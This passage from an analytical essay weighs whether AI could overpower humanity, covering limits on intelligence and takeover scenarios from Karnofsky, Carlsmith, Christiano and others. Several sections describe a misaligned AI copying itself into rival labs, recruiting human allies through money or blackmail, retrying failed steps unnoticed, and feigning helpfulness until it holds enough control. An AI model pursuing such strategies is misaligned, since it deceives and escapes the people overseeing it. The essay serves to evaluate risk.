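An AI that could predict its opponents' moves and talk people into helping it would still have to carry out its plan. If the plan called for a new weapon, someone would have to obtain the materials, then build and test a prototype, while other people might be trying to stop them. The strong claim is about what AI could achieve, so it depends on how much of this work better thinking can shorten or avoid.

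An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay that introduced the "country of geniuses", suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
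- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are so unpredictable that no forecaster could do much better than today's.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and governments can block an invention that works, as they have often done with nuclear power.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

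Amodei thinks these factors will hold AI back a great deal at first and less later, as it finds ways around all of them except physical laws. For instance, it might learn from cells in a dish what used to require experiments on live animals. He doesn't expect superintelligent AI to transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that extra intelligence would add very little.

He wrote the list with helpful AI in mind. A company with a new drug has to spend years on clinical trials, but an AI designing a poison would not seek regulatory approval. It would, however, have to deal with people who wanted to find it and shut it down.

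### Where AI-assisted science gets stuck

Scientists who use AI already seem to be running into some of these limits. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

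Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking what it had produced. To check a prediction about what a protein does, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

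The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many keen users of AI, and it relies on their own estimates of the time they save. The backlog could also be growing without discovery having slowed, because scientists may be running as many experiments as before but have more ideas waiting.

AI can direct laboratory machines, but so far only for a narrow range of work. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that real automated labs can mostly do some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The labs can also be extremely expensive.

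Scientists mostly use general-purpose chatbots for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how much AI could speed up different fields. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of that study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current models could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. The researchers call these scenarios, not forecasts.

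Amdahl's law shows why other fields might gain much less. If AI did all of scientists' desk work instantly, a scientist who spent a sixteenth of their time on physical work could get 16 times as much done, but one who spent half their time in the laboratory could only double their output.

### Getting more from each experiment

Slow experiments delay a researcher less if the researcher needs fewer of them. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds is poisoning a cell culture, and each test takes a month. Someone who tested the compounds one at a time would need about 500 tests on average, which would take more than 40 years. If a test can cover a mixture of compounds, a better experimenter could test half of the remaining compounds each time and find the poisonous one in ten months. An even better experimenter could work out ten mixtures in advance, test them all at once, and find it in one month.

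Nobody could do it with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 possibilities. It would also still take a month, since the cells take that long to react. Real experiments are noisier than this and rarely divide the possibilities so neatly. Still, the example shows how better thinking can replace much laboratory work, but not all of it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so design a better next experiment.

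Better instruments can help even more, because one measurement can then give much more information than a yes or no. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

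CRISPR is a good example of a discovery delayed by the lack of an idea. But Amodei chose it with hindsight, and we don't know how many equally promising ideas would have failed. He also argues that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another possible explanation is that a scientist who has made one big discovery gets better equipment and students for the next. His factor of ten is therefore an informed guess by someone who has worked in the field.

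Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an example of how slowly AI learns in the real world. The cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on the road are dangerous and each round of testing could be only somewhat larger than the last. AI Futures replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning on real roads doesn't have to take decades, and AI could catch up by learning more from each hour of experience.

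This is a good reply to anyone who treats the two decades as a fixed minimum, although teenagers start with sixteen years of practice at moving around in the world. But learning more from data helps only if the data exist. Even someone who learned everything possible from patients who had taken a drug for one year might not know what it does after twenty years.

### A billion robots

Manufacturing takes time even when the design is finished. An AI that started with 1,000 robots and used them to build more would need about 20 doublings to reach a billion. That would take 20 years if each doubling took a year, or five years if the AI improved the factories enough to cut the doubling time to three months. Five years would be extremely fast for industry, but it is a long time to hide the mines, power stations and factories that a billion robots require.

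Taking over existing factories would be quicker than building new ones. The AI in Amodei's essay can order materials and give people instructions over the internet, so it could also earn money and hire people who might not know who they were working for. But depending on suppliers would leave it vulnerable if they found out. Secretly getting a small batch of something dangerous made would be far easier than replacing the world's industry. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the AI has to keep its own power stations running after it attacks.

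### Weather, pinball and people

Neil Lawrence's point that more computing power stops helping beyond some horizon holds for *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every *T* days, a forecast lasts for

*t* = *T* × log₂(largest acceptable error/starting error)

When errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Measurements a million times more precise add 40 days. To add a year, they would have to be about 10^55 times more precise. An error that starts at the width of an atom would grow to 1,000 kilometres in about 106 days.

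In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this mathematics to argue that intelligence has a ceiling at some tasks. Their main example is weather forecasting. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less well than the average for that place and time of year. More intelligence can't remove this limit, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum physics leaves some uncertainty even at the scale of atoms.

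AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence would be no better at it. In chess, it is possible to play much better than people do. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times before it comes back, because the ball's path is chaotic. A machine could still play better than a person by reacting faster or by choosing shots that keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

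A planner can often avoid relying on predictions it can't make. A casino can't predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but if customers place 10,000 equal bets on red or black at a wheel with one zero, it has a better than 99% chance of making a profit. One commenter in the online discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that an AI asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A planner can also keep correcting its course, as a driver does in a gusty wind.

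Chaos therefore makes some takeover stories much less believable than others. AI Impacts dismisses the idea that an AI could say something to one person that slightly changed their tone of voice with the next, starting a chain of events that led someone to build deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could predict every link in the chain. The objection applies less to Yudkowsky's protein factory, because the AI only has to find someone willing to mix the ingredients, and it can ask many people.

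Human brains also seem to be partly chaotic. AI Impacts says that, to the extent they are, even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. That would prevent an AI from manipulating someone by testing thousands of arguments on a simulation of them and using the one that worked. But human con artists don't need simulations either, and people are predictable in many ways that matter. For example, we can predict that most employees will come to work on Monday without predicting what their individual neurons will do. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on how well anyone can be manipulated is fairly low, but says it hasn't yet made the obvious check of how well people have managed to brainwash each other.

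### Problems that stay hard for any computer

Some problems are difficult even when nothing about them is uncertain. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tried a billion trillion of them every second would need almost eleven billion years to try them all. As with making the weather measurements a thousand times better, making the computer a thousand times faster would bring only a small gain, because it could search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time.

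This limit applies to someone who tries every key, but a better thinker may find a shortcut. Claude's attack on HAWK was such a shortcut, and it would help an attacker more than any realistic amount of extra hardware. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a scheme has no such weakness. They know only that capable people have looked for one and failed, and AI has made that less reassuring.

A planner may also not need the perfect answer. The best general methods for solving the travelling salesman problem exactly take exponentially longer as the number of cities grows, but a delivery company can use a route 1% longer than the shortest, and ordinary software can find one quickly. Computational difficulty is therefore a good defence against an attacker who needs one exact answer, such as a key, but a much weaker one against an AI that could succeed with any of many imperfect plans.

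### Opponents who notice

Human opposition differs from the other limits because people can respond to what the AI does. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working, has about a 12% chance of succeeding. If the AI improved enough to raise each step's chance to 95%, the plan's chance would rise to about 36%. If the AI stayed at 90% but could retry each failed step once because nobody noticed the failure, the plan's chance would be about 82%.

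In this example, being able to fail in secret helps the AI more than being better at each step. Defenders may therefore gain more from detecting failed attempts than from making each attempt somewhat harder. But they have to recognise that an AI made the attempt. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies blame human hackers instead.

### Power rather than intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger comes from AI's power to change the world, not from its intelligence. Like Vinding, they think we can do much more than our distant ancestors because of our knowledge and tools, not our brains. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that this has to give it more power, because people can decide what AI has access to. For example, a company can give each system only the access its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when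 share prices move too fast.

They also expect people to be slow to hand over important decisions. One company's AI tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even useful technologies can take decades to spread. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it.

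AI Futures thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. While hospitals hesitated over official AI tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI Futures cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI wouldn't need access to every factory if one army gave it control of enough weapons.

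The doctors are better evidence about advice than about control, since a doctor can still ignore a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs its own study. That is reasonable in an essay mainly about the economy, but their argument therefore doesn't cover one of the most likely ways for an AI to acquire power.

Their other main argument is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than *people acting with the help of AI*, because people who use a new model can do whatever it can do. They accept that chess is an exception, because a person using a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool and keep control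 of the overall system.

Comparing advanced AI with people who have AI is much fairer than comparing it with people who have none. But if those people only agree with what the AI proposes, they can do no more with it than it could do alone. They then match the AI only as long as it does what they ask, and the doom argument is about an AI that doesn't do what people ask.

### A human chief executive with AI engineers

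In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a more detailed reason to think that humans assisted by AI could compete with AI acting alone. They distinguish between *short-term AI*, which produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and *long-term AI*, which pursues strategies over years. They imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI.

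They expect AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any. The further ahead anyone plans, the more chance and other people's decisions matter, so extra intelligence helps less. A strategy that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves may be brilliant in chess but fragile in business. If they are right, a hostile AI planning to take over the world would have its smallest advantage in long-term planning, where it would most need a large one, while its opponents would have excellent AI for everything else.

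As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on tests for military service. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If raw intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, they would expect leaders to come from the very top of the range.

The same figures also provide some evidence against them. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so heads of more complicated organisations tended to be more intelligent. AI Impacts suggests that companies may accept somewhat less intelligence in exchange for charisma or other skills. In any case, differences between people are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

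AI Impacts also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It agrees that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but thinks the remaining advantage is unlikely to be close to zero. One reader of the original essay objected that the AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. That standard is impossible to meet, but they do give only a reason to expect a smaller advantage, without proving how small it would be.

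Recent achievements don't settle the question either. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean worked for 11 days, but Barak and Edelman would call this a short-term goal because a computer could check each step. A better test would be whether AI could run a company for several years against good competitors and do better than people with equally good AI advisers.

### Help that people can check

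AI on the human side is useful only if people can rely on its work, but they don't always have to trust the AI itself, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could use short-term AI to write software with a formal proof that it is secure against certain attacks. If a reliable program checks the proof, people can rely on that security even if the AI that wrote the software was disloyal.

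Other kinds of help are harder to check. If an AI inspects a power company's network, finds 100 weaknesses and reports 99, engineers can confirm that the 99 are real and that the repairs work, but they can't tell from the list that one is missing. They could ask a different AI to look again, provided the two weren't working together. People may not know whether advice about strategy was honest until they have followed it.

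AI Futures compares the problem to espionage. A good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Organisations facing such enemies need good computer security, but they also need to know whether any of their staff are secretly working for the other side. AI Futures thinks that controls like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because they give people time to find something better, but it doesn't expect them to work against a superintelligence.

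Intelligence agencies don't rely on loyalty alone, though. They also limit what each employee can see, which limits the damage one traitor can do. Giving an AI only the access it needs follows the same principle. This works well as long as most of the staff are loyal. It would work much less well if the same enemy had recruited all of them, and an organisation that used copies of a single model for all its work could be in that position without knowing it.

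## Whether the claim is a straw man

Some people who worry about AI think the debate over superhuman ability is irrelevant to their concerns. They say critics attack the idea of a godlike machine that can do anything, while careful writers assume only that AI systems will be capable, numerous and in use almost everywhere. If they are right, the strong claim is a straw man, and showing that no AI can forecast the weather a year ahead or outwit eight billion people would not address the real reasons for concern.

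The online essay *what if superintelligence is just weak* makes this complaint about Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Ball wrote that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence will be able to "do anything", and he disagreed. According to the essay, he implies that an AI would have to be omnipotent and omniscient to wipe us out, when it would only have to be better than us.

Being better than us might well be enough, but that could mean better than each of us or better than all of us together. It could also mean having a superhuman *mind* or achieving superhuman *outcomes*. The Go program AlphaGo was superhuman only in mind, and only at one task. A billion AI workers, each no more able than a good office worker, might together defeat every army on Earth, which no human group has done. The strong claim is about outcomes, so an argument for AI risk can depend on it without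 assuming a superhuman mind.

### Human-level AI that defeats everyone

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think the danger relies on "superintelligence" or on Bostrom's cognitive superpowers. In his scenario, AIs that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do win because there are several hundred million of them to begin with and they cooperate.

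He compares them to a population preparing a revolution. They mostly behave and avoid isolated attacks that would fail, while companies give them more work and perhaps control of robots and military drones. Their main weakness is that people could attack or switch off the places where most of their servers are. They would therefore need a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories. They might get human allies to rent it for them, using money, blackmail or a promise of good treatment after the takeover, so that it would belong to people on paper. Or they might stay on a company's own servers and appear to be earning the company money. From there they could build weapons, or hack other people's, until they were stronger than everyone else.

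Each of these AIs has an ordinary mind, but Karnofsky says they could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He expects to miscommunicate with anyone who doesn't believe that AI could defeat "all of humanity combined". He doesn't think this requires superintelligence, but he relies on the strong claim more openly than almost anyone, so critics who dispute that claim are disputing what he actually says.

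His argument also assumes that most of the AIs join the takeover attempt. He discussed this in a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded after he had joined Anthropic. He guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. If almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he thought we would be in a lot of trouble. But he also thought AIs of roughly human ability might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power. People could then use them to do millions of person-years of safety research within months, and AIs at responsible companies could help catch the rogue ones.

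In the same interview, Karnofsky described a strategy that involves much less fighting. An AI with bad goals could be honest and helpful, and wait while people learned to trust it, made it more capable, let it write everyone's code and put it in charge of more and more. It would act only once it controlled so much that there was little left to fight over. The AI would still end up stronger than humanity, but mostly because people had made it so.

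### Carlsmith's lower bar

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets the bar for each AI system lower than superintelligence and lower than AGI. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand what power would let them do.
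2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power and do great harm, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
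6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

"Advanced capabilities" means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. An AI could meet this condition and still be very bad at many other things. Carlsmith deliberately includes systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He says he has never heard of a level of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, and he doubts there is one.

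Because the first premise sets a low bar, the question of whether AI could overpower humanity is left to the fifth. Carlsmith points out that an AI could be far better than the best individual workers and still not be better than the best human organisations, especially if those organisations had good technology and AI to help them. He goes through what a power-seeking system would need, including secrecy, money, computing power and human help, and the difficulties each involves. For instance, a system would need a factory to make its own chips, and such a factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide.

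His argument doesn't depend on one AI ruling the world. No single person or government rules it now, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to it. Many AIs could likewise compete with one another for power and leave people with no say. He thinks our position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power and controlled most scientific and economic growth.

The fifth premise still requires AI systems as a whole to gain and keep power that people are trying to take back, which is the strong claim applied to all AI systems together. But Carlsmith only says it might be true. In 2021 he put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5%. He gave the first a 65% chance, which implies about 8% for the other five together. A year later he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

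### Conquest with ordinary weapons

People sometimes use the Spanish conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI wouldn't need anything as exotic as Yudkowsky's self-copying machines. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and two years later the Aztec empire had fallen. The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder, some resistance to the diseases they brought, and many thousands of local allies, and they won with familiar battles and sieges. Similarly, they argue, an AI might need only drones, robots, engineered viruses and cyberattacks. Stuxnet, for example, a computer worm written by human programmers, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed that everything was fine.

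One version of the story begins with an AI that advises its developer on research. It secretly puts copies of itself into rival companies' systems, so the world's leading laboratories believe they have competing AIs when they all have the same one. It then gives each of them a steady supply of useful inventions and encourages them to automate their factories and armies, which they are eager to do because their rivals are doing it too. On this view, building an economy that can run without people is harder for the AI than killing them, and people would gladly help build it.

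The weapons in this story are ordinary rather than superhuman technology, but the story still includes a superhuman mind and a superhuman outcome. The AI has to break into some of the best-protected companies in the world and then deceive every intelligence agency for years. Even the weapons may be less ordinary than they sound, since nobody can be sure how a new virus will spread without testing it, and a virus that kills most of its victims leaves fewer people to pass it on.

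The Spanish conquest is good evidence that a few advantages can decide a war against a divided opponent. But the conquistadors were themselves a human group, and they conquered one empire at a time. They never had to beat everyone at once, including opponents with similar weapons.

### Coups by people who have AI

A small group of people could also use AI to seize power for themselves. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk. The plot in the earlier example, which needed 1,000 people, had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of holding together. If obedient AI did the work of 950 of them, the chance would rise to about 61%.

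A president might replace reluctant soldiers with drones run by AI. Or someone inside an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to that person, then wait for the army to start using those models. The 80,000 Hours interview describes preventing such "secret loyalties" as among the most useful work on AI security.

The AI in these scenarios only has to do a soldier's or an official's job about as well as a person would, so the weak claim is nearly enough. A coup in one country isn't a superhuman outcome, since people have carried out hundreds without AI. The danger is therefore real whether or not the strong claim is true.

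But a national coup is a much smaller disaster than the one in the doom argument. The country's citizens would lose power to other people, and foreign governments would remain. To make their rule worldwide and permanent, the plotters would have to overcome every other country, which no human group has ever done, and many of those countries would have capable AI too. Even then, a few humans would still decide humanity's future, although permanent rule by five people would be nearly as great a loss as rule by machines.

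### Losing control without a fight

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the usual picture of an AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks this is probably not what will happen, and offers two other scenarios.

The first is about goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to reduce the number of crimes people report, because it can count the reports. Training it to prevent crime is much harder, because unreported crimes aren't counted. An automated police force might therefore suppress complaints and give people a false sense of security. Companies might increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors trying to do some good with their money might have advisers who only made them feel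 they were succeeding.

At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But the system would grow too complicated for them to repair without AI, and the AI that helped them would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

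In his second story, training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and they would go on being useful for as long as that helped them gain more. Eventually society would depend so much on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, after which these systems would no longer have a reason to behave well. Control might also be lost without a visible disaster, for example if a general gave an order to an automated army and it ignored him.

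In both stories, AI systems together become more capable than humanity, though no single system has to. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano talked about delegating the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he said, people have created a collective system "much more powerful than humans", which could stop them from changing their minds.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the desire for influence as well. It argues that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever planned to take it. It starts by observing that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people reasonably well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because none of these systems can work without people.

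In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and soldiers, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that destroyed all its believers would usually die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without believers.

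These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In *relative disempowerment*, people are comfortable but no longer matter much. If the economy grew tenfold while humans' share of income fell from all of it to a fifth, people would be twice as rich, but AI systems would direct the other four-fifths. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

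Their argument needs AI that is better or cheaper than people at almost every job, including management and government. That is a demanding assumption, somewhat stronger than the weak claim, but it doesn't require AI to defeat humanity while humanity still has its strength. In the earlier chess comparison, people give away their queen and rooks before the game begins. AI would end up with something no human ruler has ever had, an economy that doesn't need workers, but it would get this through the handover rather than by winning a contest. This case comes closest to not needing the strong claim, followed closely by Christiano's first story.

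### Whether people would let it happen

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat people who refuse to hand over so much. A company that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 10% a year with AI in charge while the other grows by 3% a year with people in charge. After twenty years, the first economy would be 3.7 times as large as the second. These growth rates are invented to illustrate how a cautious country could go from being its neighbour's equal to being at its mercy within a generation.

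Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios of this kind underestimate people. A sociologist would expect losers from such a change to organise and fight back, he argues, but in these scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, and every feedback loop makes the problem worse.

He also points out that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly lead to strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI could run a country. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity" because it would come from people's anticipation of the technology, not the technology itself.

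Some history supports him. Carlsmith notes that accidents led several countries to use much less nuclear power, and that governments and scientists have largely avoided cloning humans even though someone might have profited from it. Less encouragingly, he also notes that a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and that governments have known about climate change for decades without solving it. One difference is that nuclear accidents are sudden and frightening, while the climate has changed slowly, as Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to do.

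Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but they might not succeed. Resistance could even make things worse. In Christiano's second story, a breakdown of automated systems is most likely to become permanent during a time of conflict.

If people did resist seriously, however, a believer in gradual disempowerment would have to explain why people would lose. They might lose to other people who had more AI, which would be a war or a trade rivalry between human groups. Or the AI systems might stop them, in which case the argument depends on the strong claim. Kulveit and colleagues can do without that claim only if people fail to act while they are still strong enough. So the crux of their case is mostly a judgement about politics, which research on AI capabilities can't settle.

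### Modest premises and extreme conclusions

Sceptics sometimes make the opposite complaint, that advocates claim AI could kill everyone, then, when someone objects, retreat to the modest claim that AI might be very good at hacking, and return to talking about extinction once the objector has left. This is called a motte-and-bailey argument, after the castles whose defenders could retreat from an exposed courtyard (the bailey) to a tower on a mound (the motte) until the attackers went away.

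Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the risk seriously but describe the gap between the two claims well. They agree that AI wouldn't have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous. For instance, if thousands of organisations used the same model, it could make the same mistake in all of them at once. But they say this doesn't show that moderately capable AI could cause an existential outcome, by which they mean human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment.

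Extinction and permanent disempowerment need separate explanations. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. An argument for permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would not only hand over many decisions but also lose every realistic way of taking them back.

If *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation and *E* is any of these permanent outcomes, then

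P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, and a 95% chance that humanity would recover from it. The first term is then only 1% (20% × 5%). Proving that the 20% was right would show that AI is extremely dangerous, but not that it will probably end humanity. The last term covers a gradual loss of control, and evidence about cyberattacks or engineered viruses is barely relevant to it.

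Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating intelligence as a measure of danger. An AI's power depends on whether it can act without supervision, what resources it can use, which decisions people let it make and how well it works with other systems. A mediocre model that controls a country's electricity grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

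Karnofsky has a reasonable defence against the charge of switching claims. An argument can legitimately start from modest premises and reach an extreme conclusion if the steps in between are good, and he sets out his steps in detail. The weakest step is probably the assumption that AIs at rival companies would act together, and he has since drawn attention to it himself.

The charge also mostly doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who states the modest premise and the extreme one separately and thinks the first could easily be true without the second. He answers a related complaint, that the arguments for AI risk have "drifted" over the years as earlier versions ran into problems. He sees some drift but says the basic idea has stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and those with the wrong goals might have reasons to disempower people. He never thought this idea depended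 on a sudden jump in ability.

That fairly describes what the arguments share, but they need different evidence. Showing that no AI will suddenly leap ahead of all its rivals would answer Bostrom's takeover scenario but barely weaken the case for gradual disempowerment. Evidence that companies are replacing employees with AI supports the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues, but gives little support to the idea that one AI could kill everyone in an afternoon.

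Much of the apparent switching may also be disagreement between people. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster, while Carlsmith thinks it unlikely but still far too likely, and neither has to defend the other's estimate. The charge of switching is fair against anyone who says that everyone will almost certainly die but, when asked how, describes a future in which people live comfortably with little influence.

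### Which critics attack a straw man

A critic who argues that AI can't be dangerous because it won't be omnipotent is attacking a straw man, since even the most alarming texts don't depend on AI being omnipotent. An AI that couldn't predict next month's weather might still be able to defeat us, just as Cortés took Mexico without being omnipotent. If *what if superintelligence is just weak* describes Ball's argument accurately, the complaint against it is justified. His remark about what many people in AI safety assume is easier to defend. Readers of the MIRI employee's primer, which compares humans and dogs, could understandably conclude that a superintelligence could do nearly anything.

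Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* attacks what is only partly a straw man. It grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might become generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, and then lists checkpoints that a rogue AI would have to pass to cause our extinction. This doesn't assume a godlike machine, and asking for the steps is the right way to test the strong claim. But the essay also says that discussions of AI risk often assume that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. Carlsmith doesn't argue that way. He calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight", and points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The checkpoints also leave out Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which no AI has to go rogue.

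Grace doesn't exaggerate her opponents' view, since the AI in her counterarguments is only somewhat more capable than the best human. Yudkowsky and Soares rely throughout their book on the claim that AI could defeat humanity as a whole, and Karnofsky put it in his title, so critics who deny it are not attacking a straw man when they answer these writers. They go wrong only if they then dismiss the dangers that don't depend on that claim. Even if the critics are right about superhuman AI, a general could still use obedient drones to take over his own country, or voters could leave one decision after another to machines until they could no longer take any of them back.
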